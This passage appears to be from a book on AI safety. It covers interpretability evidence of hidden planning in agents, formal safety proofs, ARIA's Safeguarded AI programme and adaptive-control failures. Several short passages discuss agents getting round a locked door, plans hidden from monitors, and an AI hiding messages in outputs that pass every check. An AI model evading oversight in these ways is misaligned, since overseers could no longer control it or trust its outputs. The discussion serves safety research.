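Sokoban gives better evidence of planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban puzzles with an actor-critic method. Its network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps its activations from one move to the next. It has no separate transition model or search procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new puzzles, while an agent that simulated possible futures with an explicit model solved 84%.

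Guez and colleagues used the agent's behaviour to judge whether it was planning. One sign was that it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles when they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, although it had nothing new to look at. An agent that only followed fixed habits would not benefit from waiting. But this result doesn't show what the agent computes during the delay.

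In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in the agent's activations. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. Each probe was given only the 32 activations for its square, yet did far better than one given the puzzle directly. The predictions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends, and the agent often replaced one that turned out to be blocked. The predictions also became more accurate while the agent stood still.

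To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When made at the last layer, these changes led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

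Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Some of the network's activations form grids that match the puzzle, which the researchers call path channels. In one channel, a high value at a square means a box there will move right. The network's weights copy this value to the next square on the right, where the push would take the box. At a wall, the network produces a negative value that spreads back along the route and erases it. If two routes compete, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

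These weights are part of a transition function, because they encode where a push takes a box and which pushes are impossible. The training reward penalized every step, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes a short route anyway, because the two ends of a short route meet first.

The agent relies on this machinery. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. When the researchers made the weights that extend routes 40% stronger, an agent trained on 10-by-10 grids could solve a 40-by-40 puzzle. They probably could not have predicted this improvement if they had misunderstood the mechanism.

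Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because its grid fits the network's layout and the result of every push is certain. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that uses a neural network to suggest moves and a search that uses the rules of chess to check them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search to see whether the network looks ahead by itself. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't.

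For each puzzle, researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied one square's activations into its run on the original board. Most squares made little difference, but the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had a large effect. Replacing that square's activations in one layer lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by an amount that would reduce a 50% probability to 13%. A probe could also identify that later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

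Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions where look-ahead was likely, and followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. Leela is also a less surprising case than the Sokoban agent because it learned by imitating the results of searches, so a planner had produced its training data.

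The network doesn't always play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read the network's preferred move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Most of them called for a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

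Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour cautious play, which is sensible in most games. When they pushed the activations away from caution, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved. The training method would not have rewarded the original mistakes, because 93.1% of Leela's search effort went to the correct move in these positions. The network had apparently extended its caution from positions where it helps to positions where it does harm.

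### A map with impossible streets

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests whether a network that performs well has learned how its world works, as the Othello and Sokoban results might suggest. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi trips. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

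Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the directions fitted any single map. If the corridor robot never slipped, "forward, forward, back" and "forward" would leave it in the same cell, so the same moves should be possible afterwards. Similarly, two routes to the same intersection should allow the same onward routes. The networks often failed this test. The map the researchers reconstructed from one network's directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have needed flyovers.

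This mattered when conditions changed. Forcing a detour at about one turn in a hundred cut one network's success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random wanderings, which cover far more of the possible turns than efficient trips do, had a more coherent map and handled detours much better. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games did well on tests of coherence, while the one trained on championship games did badly.

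Vafa and colleagues tried a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions accurately, then gave it a little extra training to predict the forces on them. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers looked for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

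A network can predict an orbit without representing forces. Each planet follows an ellipse, so a network given enough past positions can continue the curve, much as Kepler could before Newton. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. After the researchers changed how a network represented positions and added noise during training, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, too few to fit an ellipse, its activations represented Newtonian forces.

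This is a partial rebuttal. It shows that a general-purpose network can learn the underlying law, but the researchers chose restrictions that suited a problem they already understood. It also supports Vafa and colleagues' main point, that accurate predictions don't show which model a network has learned. But their force test also has a weakness, because a network might contain the right information and still fail to use it after a little extra training.

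### Inside language models

Researchers have found similar representations in large language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. These representations map where places are but don't predict anything about actions.

The clearest evidence of planning comes from poetry, where a model picked the ending of a line in advance and wrote toward it without putting the plan into words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation,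 it used "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". Similar insertions worked in about 70% of 25 poems.

This planning seems limited. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen studied open models with up to 14 billion parameters in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The models that planned could represent a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it, and larger models did this better. In couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. Current leading models are much stronger than these models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the results may understate what they can do.

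There is also evidence against a single, unified world model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum post, discusses a method for editing facts in language models. After researchers changed the location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. If the model kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have changed both responses. The post suggests that researchers may have overlooked a unified world model, or that one may appear only in more capable systems. The edit might also have changed only one of several places where the model keeps the fact.

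Sandmann and colleagues point out that language models can override their own answers too. In work they cite, researchers could read the correct answer from a model's middle layers, but its last layers replaced it when the prompt contained false examples.

### Why hidden planning matters for safety

The models in these networks are partial and fit the tasks the networks were trained on. Training improves whatever raises the score, and representing a street that no efficient trip uses doesn't raise a taxi network's score. Only some of the networks use their models to plan. The evidence for planning is strongest for the Sokoban agent, good for Leela in tactical positions, and still thin for language models.

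Even limited planning makes it harder to show by testing that a model-less agent is safe, because the agent can do more than repeat behaviour that feedback has strengthened. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent can plan a new route when a wall appears in the middle of a puzzle. If a similar agent worked in a building and somebody locked a door to keep it out of a room, it might find another way in that it had never tried during testing.

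Model-based agents also lose some of their advantage. An engineer can record every position that Leela's search examines, but the network that suggests moves also does some look-ahead, which the record leaves out. Adding an explicit planner to a system doesn't ensure that all of the system's planning happens in that planner.

Probes might make hidden plans visible. An engineer could use the Sokoban agent's path channels to predict its moves more than ten steps in advance, which would leave time to stop it. However, the researchers knew what a Sokoban plan should look like, and could check their readings against the agent's later moves. It is much less clear what to look for in an agent that manages a company's computers. Even a correct reading of the plan may not be enough to predict what an agent will do. In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, an engineer who read Leela's look-ahead would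 have expected a sacrifice, but the network would have played something else.

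## Safety proofs that rest on a world model

Engineers who have a model of how a machine's actions affect its surroundings can try to prove that the machine is safe before switching it on. The proof protects people only as far as the model matches the world. Engineers have proved useful properties of small controllers and critical software this way. Nobody has done it for a general-purpose AI agent, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can.

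### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of the idea. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

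In the corridor, the slip probabilities are the world model and "no more than one trip in 500 ends in the stairwell" is the specification. The verifier calculates the chance of a fall. Without a world model, it could confirm that the robot always tries to move toward the dock, but it couldn't calculate how often the robot falls.

The verifier uses this world model to check the robot. The robot doesn't have to plan with it and might have no model of its own, although proofs about controllers without models raise further problems. The AI that produced the robot's policy can also remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that the robot's behaviour is safe.

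Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. The table gives some of the grades.

| Part | Weak form | Stronger form | Very demanding form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification | Judges' intuitions about whether the system is safe | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete statement of what people want in every context |
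| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search with a known limit on how much it has missed | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

### Reachable states

The simplest check is to work out which states a machine could get into. After one move from cell 3, the corridor robot is in cell 2 or at the dock. After two, it could be in cell 1, and after three, in the stairwell. This proves that the robot can't fall in its first two moves, however often it slips. But a fall is possible on the third move, so a check that only reports whether a fall is possible can't certify the whole trip.

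A probabilistic version asks how likely the robot is to reach the stairwell. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the chances of eventually falling from cells 1, 2 and 3, then

f₁ = 0.1 + 0.9f₂

f₂ = 0.1f₁ + 0.9f₃

f₃ = 0.1f₂

The solution is f₁ = 91/820, f₂ = 10/820 and f₃ = 1/820. The method is exact, but the number of equations can grow quickly. Ten robots in ten such corridors have nearly 10 million combined states, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Machines with continuous positions and speeds have infinitely many states.

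### A certificate for the corridor

A barrier certificate avoids solving for every state. The engineer gives each state a danger score, V, that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score. This is because a run that ends when it reaches an unsafe state has a final score of at least 1, and the average final score across all runs can't be higher than the starting score.

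For the corridor, the engineer can use V(i) = (1/9)^i, where i is the cell number. The expected score after a move from cell i is

0.9 × (1/9)^(i+1) + 0.1 × (1/9)^(i−1) = (0.1 + 0.9) × (1/9)^i = (1/9)^i

The expected score therefore stays the same at every step. The stairwell's score is 1 and cell 3's is 1/729, so the chance of a fall is at most 1/729. The exact chance, 1/820, is slightly lower because the dock also has a small score, which the bound ignores. Both figures meet the specification of at most one fall in 500 trips.

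The same line of algebra would work for a corridor of a thousand cells. It also extends to ten robots, because the engineer can add their scores. The chance that any of them falls is at most 10/729, provided that one robot's behaviour doesn't make another more likely to slip.

A certificate is usually much harder to find than to check. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme that she directs, therefore proposes that AI systems search for certificates and that a small, trusted program check them. A bad suggestion would then waste time but not produce a false proof.

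The certificate depends on the slip probability. If the floor is wet and the true probability is 0.2, the chance of a fall rises to 1/85, and the certificate is invalid because each move raises the expected score by about 89%. The engineer could have allowed for this with the more cautious score V(i) = (1/4)^i, which works for any slip probability up to 0.2. But it proves only that the chance of a fall is at most 1/64, which doesn't satisfy the specification.

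### A shield that stops the robot

A shield checks each action that an agent proposes and blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose the robot can also stop and wait for a person to help. Stopping always works, and no move carries the robot more than one cell. The shield allows moves from cells 3 and 2, because even the worst result is a cell where the robot can still stop. From cell 1, a move could end in the stairwell, so the shield makes the robot stop.

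According to this model, the robot never falls. One trip in 91 ends with a call for help on a dry floor, and one in 21 on a wet floor. The proof that the robot never falls doesn't use the slip probability, so it holds on both floors.

Engineers call this kind of model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that safety guarantees need soundness more than precision. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The shield's model still has to allow for events such as the robot sliding two cells on a patch of oil or its brake failing.

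Ammann describes a similar design, called black-box simplex, in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead, which partly answers the objection that proofs about complex systems will hold only for short periods. However, the design requires a safe fallback, such as stopping a robot in a corridor. Some situations have none, since an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and nobody can take back a leaked secret.

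### What a hundred observed moves can support

If a proof does use the slip probability, somebody has to estimate it. Suppose an engineer records 100 moves and sees 10 slips. A standard 95% interval for the slip probability, q, runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With r = q/(1 − q), the chance of a fall from cell 3 is

r³ / (1 + r + r² + r³)

At the bottom of the interval this is about 1 in 5,300. At the top it is about 1 in 134, which is six times the original estimate and violates the specification. The specification holds only if the slip probability is below about 11.7%. If one move in ten continued to slip, the engineer would have to record about 1,400 moves to bring the top of the interval below that.

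The calculation also assumes that slips are equally likely in every cell. Because trips start at cell 3, about 89 of the 100 recorded moves would start there, 10 at cell 2 and only one at cell 1. The data contain very little information about the cells nearest the stairs. Suppose the robot slips on one move in 18 from cell 3, but on half its moves from cells 1 and 2. It would still slip on one move in ten overall, but the chance of a fall would be 1 in 52, well outside the engineer's range.

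The other assumption is that slips are independent. If the robot normally slips on one move in 18, but slips half the time on the move right after a slip because its wheels are wet, the chance of a fall is about 1 in 67. The robot would slip on fewer than one move in ten overall. Recording more moves would narrow the interval, but it would not correct either mistake unless the engineer also checked where and when the slips happened.

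Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. For a system that makes one decision per second, 99% confidence over a day would require an ε below about one in 8.6 million.

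### From a corridor to an open world

Most useful AI systems have to interact with people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anybody can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest instead using a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check all of them. But if the set is too broad, it may rule out every useful action. For example, a person could always push a robot down the stairs, so the engineer has to assume that nobody will.

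People also change their behaviour in response to a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. Similarly, if a company gives an AI system control of its purchasing, suppliers may change their prices and managers may stop checking orders, so a model based on last year's records would no longer apply.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably. If such systems are possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't follow, because a plan can succeed if the agent predicts one course of events well enough, while a safety proof has to cover everything the agent might do. The theorems about general agents don't establish that a model accurate enough for such a proof is possible, because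 they guarantee little about rare events and nothing about irreversible ones.

Specifications are difficult for a different reason. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

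Developers can specify something easier to measure than the outcome they want, but a capable planner may satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. A hospital robot that has to keep recorded injuries low could do so by keeping injured patients away from the nurse who records injuries. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications for whole systems where possible. For instance, an engineer can require that a car not hit anything, even though nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

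Learned world models create another problem because the specification has to refer to states in the model. V-JEPA 2 predicts lists of numbers, none of which is labelled "stairwell". An engineer could train a classifier to recognise the stairwell from those numbers, but the proof would then cover only what the classifier recognises. If the classifier mistook the top of the stairs for more corridor, the robot could fall without violating the formal specification.

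Language models could write world models as programs that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues think the main difficulty will be making these programs accurate enough. Bengio favours training a network to weigh many candidate theories against the data.

### What engineers have verified so far

The best results are in software. seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system), has a complete proof that its code meets its specification. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of C code ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, later put verified components such as seL4 into real vehicles, including a helicopter. Ammann notes in her programme's plan that they held up under sustained attack by expert testers.

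In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks with 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights each, built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools can check some narrow properties of networks with millions of weights, mostly whether a small change to the input can change the output. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion weights, small by current standards, is far too large for tools to verify usefully. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular program for testing software, so he isn't hostile to the general approach.

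Software is easier to verify than the physical world because a programming language has exact rules, as chess does. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

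Even a correct proof about software assumes that the hardware works as expected. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple designed what may be the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical safety guarantees. It also aimed to build support for the idea that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

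The programme originally had separate strands for mathematical tools, specialised AI systems that could use the tools, and applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the second strand shortly before its application deadline because general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that strand to the tools.

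ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that it had hoped the programme would demonstrate a safer way to provide access to powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. That plan relied on the possibility that developers wouldn't openly release the most dangerous systems, which ARIA no longer considers realistic. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

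Her May 2026 plan says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and air traffic control rely. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

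ARIA's programme has so far produced more groundwork than finished systems. ARIA is building an open-source toolkit in which AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies on possible uses. ARIA also funded Cifuentes's theorem about general agents. But ARIA's mid-2026 account of the programme doesn't include an AI system that controls a physical process under a proven guarantee, which was the original goal.

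### The dispute over provable safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for proofs. They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check, even when they are very hard to find. People could therefore require an AI they don't trust to supply a proof with every program it writes, and build hardware that won't run programs without one.

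Tegmark and Omohundro propose that neural networks discover useful algorithms, which AI tools would then rewrite as conventional code with proofs. They expect people to deploy this code rather than the neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Similar checks would govern physical equipment. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread it would each work only if given a proof of safety.

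Dickson mainly objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Even if the proof is valid, an AI can do what it rules out if the world model behind it is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers spent their time working out what could go wrong.

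Ammann and Dalrymple's group both reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over a record of safe trips, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to forget that.

The two sides also disagree about how much certainty the proposals promise. Dickson says their supporters hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can also show that the chance of failure is at most 1%. She is right about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which allows for several kinds of probabilistic guarantee. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write that such systems would be physically unable to break their rules.

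*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more extreme worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that existing theories are accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Errors in the world model about floors, brakes and people seem much more likely to matter than revisions to physics.

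DNA synthesis is the most detailed example in the dispute. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

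Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never meant to prove which sequences are safe. In their plan, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more realistic, because people would judge what is harmful and the proof would only have to cover the machine. It is also more modest than their paper suggests, since the paper describes design software that would reject any design not "provably safe for humans".

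Ammann instead proposes checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell. This wouldn't require simulating the whole body, and it would err on the side of caution by also rejecting some useful gene therapies. But it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions sequences that somebody could insert directly into a person's cells with gene-editing tools, and a check for viral entry wouldn't detect those.

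Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and not a similar one with a hidden defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, along with hardware that reveals tampering. She accepts that buyers would still have to trust the hardware.

Another objection is that a clever AI could hide messages or harmful effects in a solution that passes every check. If there are 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. This would work for some mathematical problems, but most practical tasks have many good solutions, and she acknowledges that engineers may have to settle for limiting the amount of hidden information.

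Much depends on how soon AI can help write models and specifications. Dickson accepts that AI will speed up proofs, but he thinks models and specifications are harder, and that only a superintelligent AI would make a dramatic difference to them, by which time it would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write models well before that, much as they already help people write programs. ARIA's experience supports both of them to some extent. AI improved faster than the programme had planned for, as Ammann's argument requires, but ARIA has concentrated on software, where Dickson thinks proofs work best. ARIA's stated reasons for this are urgency and faster feedback, not any failure with physical systems.

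Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds also disagree about safeguards after deployment. Ammann wants a monitor to compare the world with the model and switch to a backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too harsh, because the guarantee has conditions and a monitor can check whether they hold.

Still, a monitor may react too slowly. After 50 moves on a wet floor, the robot will have slipped about 10 times instead of the expected 5. On a dry floor, that many slips would happen only about one time in 40. But 50 moves is about 30 trips, and by then there is roughly a 30% chance that the robot has fallen. A monitor works better with the shield, because a single two-cell slip shows at once that the shield's model is wrong.

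The most important disagreement is about which AI systems the approach could cover. Ammann says it suits areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but isn't a promising way to make chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about narrow, well-understood areas to defend the approach's feasibility, but about the dangers of advanced AI to defend its importance. He calls the approach "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong.

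Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together do a lot of good, particularly if they protected critical infrastructure from rogue AI. That seems plausible, and secure software would be valuable even if nobody ever built an AGI. But protecting some of the things a general-purpose agent might attack would not prove that the agent itself is safe.

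## Safety proofs for model-less and adaptive agents

A controller can have a safety proof even if it has no model of the machine it controls, but whoever writes the proof needs a model of at least what kind of machine it is. If the real machine differs slightly from that model, the controller may behave well for a long time and then fail.

### A proof that works for any value of a

The direct adaptive controller described earlier acts on a machine that follows x′ = ax + u, with the push u = −kx and the gain rule k′ = gx². To prove that it works, an engineer can define

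V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g)

This is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and never rises while the system runs. The first term grows with the deviation. The second grows with the distance between the gain and a + 1, which is one value that would be large enough. The rate of change of V is

V′ = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x²

V therefore falls whenever x deviates from zero. Because V can't fall below zero, the total of x² over all time can't exceed V's starting value. A deviation that kept returning would eventually push the total past this limit, so x settles at zero.

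The unknown a appears in V, but the controller never calculates V. The engineer doesn't need to know a either, because it cancels whatever its value. The engineer does need to know that the machine has this form, so the proof relies on a model even though the controller doesn't use one. The proof also assumes that a is constant, that the controller's push acts at once and in the expected direction, and that nothing else pushes. If somebody wired the motor backwards, the controller would push the machine away from its target, and the growing deviation would raise the gain faster and faster.

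The proof also covers only where the machine ends up. If the gain starts at zero and a is positive, the deviation peaks at √(x₀² + a²/g), where x₀ is the starting deviation. If x₀ and g are both 1, the peak is about 1.4 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 10. To prove that the machine never strays more than 3 units from its target, the engineer would have to know that a is below about 2.8.

### Twenty-one minutes of good behaviour

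Now suppose that a steady wind adds a constant push D, so that x′ = ax − kx + D. Once the gain is large, the deviation stays near D/(k − a) instead of reaching zero, and since it never disappears, the gain never stops rising. For a = 0, the rule becomes k′ = gD²/k², which gives

k ≈ (3gD²t)^(1/3)

With g and D both 1, the gain is about 5.6 after one minute and 12.2 after ten. The deviation shrinks from 0.18 to 0.08 over the same period, so the machine appears to be improving.

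But real actuators take time to respond. If each push arrives 0.1 seconds late, the loop is stable only while the gain k is less than π/0.2, or about 15.7. The gain reaches that value after 15.7³/3 seconds, or about 21.5 minutes. The machine then begins to swing about 2.5 times a second. Each swing is wider than the last and raises the gain further, so the controller can't recover.

A 20-minute test would not have revealed the problem unless somebody disturbed the machine. An engineer who nudged it after 15 minutes would have seen it swing back and forth several times before it settled. A weaker wind only postpones the failure. With D = 0.1, the controller would work for about 36 hours.

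### Rohrs's counterexamples

The MIT rule, an early method in adaptive control, adjusted a controller's settings in whichever direction reduced its error. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that this could make a system unstable, so researchers turned to designs based on Lyapunov functions. By the end of the 1970s, they had stability proofs for many adaptive controllers.

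These proofs assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the engineer gets this slightly wrong. In the notation of control engineering, their simulated plant was

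y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

The controller's design accounted for only the first factor. The second is a fast, well-damped response that a designer might reasonably ignore. The table shows what happened with different commands and disturbances, where t is in seconds.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
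| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, but a gain drifts until the system fails |
| 0 | 3 | Output seems to settle, but a gain drifts until the system fails |

At a frequency of 16.1, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error it should remove. The last two rows show the same gradual drift as the machine in the wind, and the time to failure was again inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output.

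Rohrs and colleagues deliberately made some of these conditions harsh. They tuned the first command to the plant's most vulnerable frequency, and the constant disturbance had to be large to cause a failure in a comparable time. But the drift appeared at every disturbance frequency they tried. They concluded that until somebody solved the problem, engineers could not consider these algorithms "serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". The stability proofs were mathematically correct, but their assumptions didn't fit any real machine.

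### What the repairs cost

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of repair. One keeps the adaptive rule and varies the command signals enough to hold the controller's settings near their correct values. The other changes the rule, and the machine in the wind, with a = 0 and g = 1, shows what some of the changed rules do.

The controller could have a dead zone, meaning it stops adapting when the deviation is below, say, 0.1. If D is 1, the gain stops at 10, safely below 15.7. But the engineer has to know roughly how strong the wind can get. If D were 2, the gain would have to reach 20 to make the deviation small enough, and the loop would fail before that.

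Another option is to let the gain decay slowly, with the rule k′ = gx² − 0.001k. The gain again levels off at 10 when D is 1, and this version tolerates a wind nearly twice as strong. But the controller can no longer remove a deviation completely. With no wind and a = 1, the machine comes to rest about 0.03 from its target.

The engineer could also cap the gain at 10. This stops the drift however strong the wind is, but if a is greater than 10, the controller can't stabilise the machine. More elaborate versions, called projection, keep several settings within chosen limits. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a form of projection can protect linear systems against unmodelled dynamics if the controller can measure the full state.

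The repairs work, but the engineer has to know more about the machine, such as limits on *a*, the delay or the disturbance. They also guarantee only that the error stays within a range proportional to the disturbance, not that it goes to zero.

A different approach is to supervise the adaptive controller. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues do this in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, where one algorithm proposes a controller and another decides whether to use it based on that controller's recent performance. This is similar to a shield, but it evaluates controllers by their results instead of predicting what each action will do.

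### The X-15 crash

Aircraft designers used adaptive control before they had proofs for it. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, and the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. As Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 monitored its own output for oscillations at frequencies where instability was likely. It raised the gain when it detected no such oscillations and lowered the gain when they appeared, which kept the gain close to the highest the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

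On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

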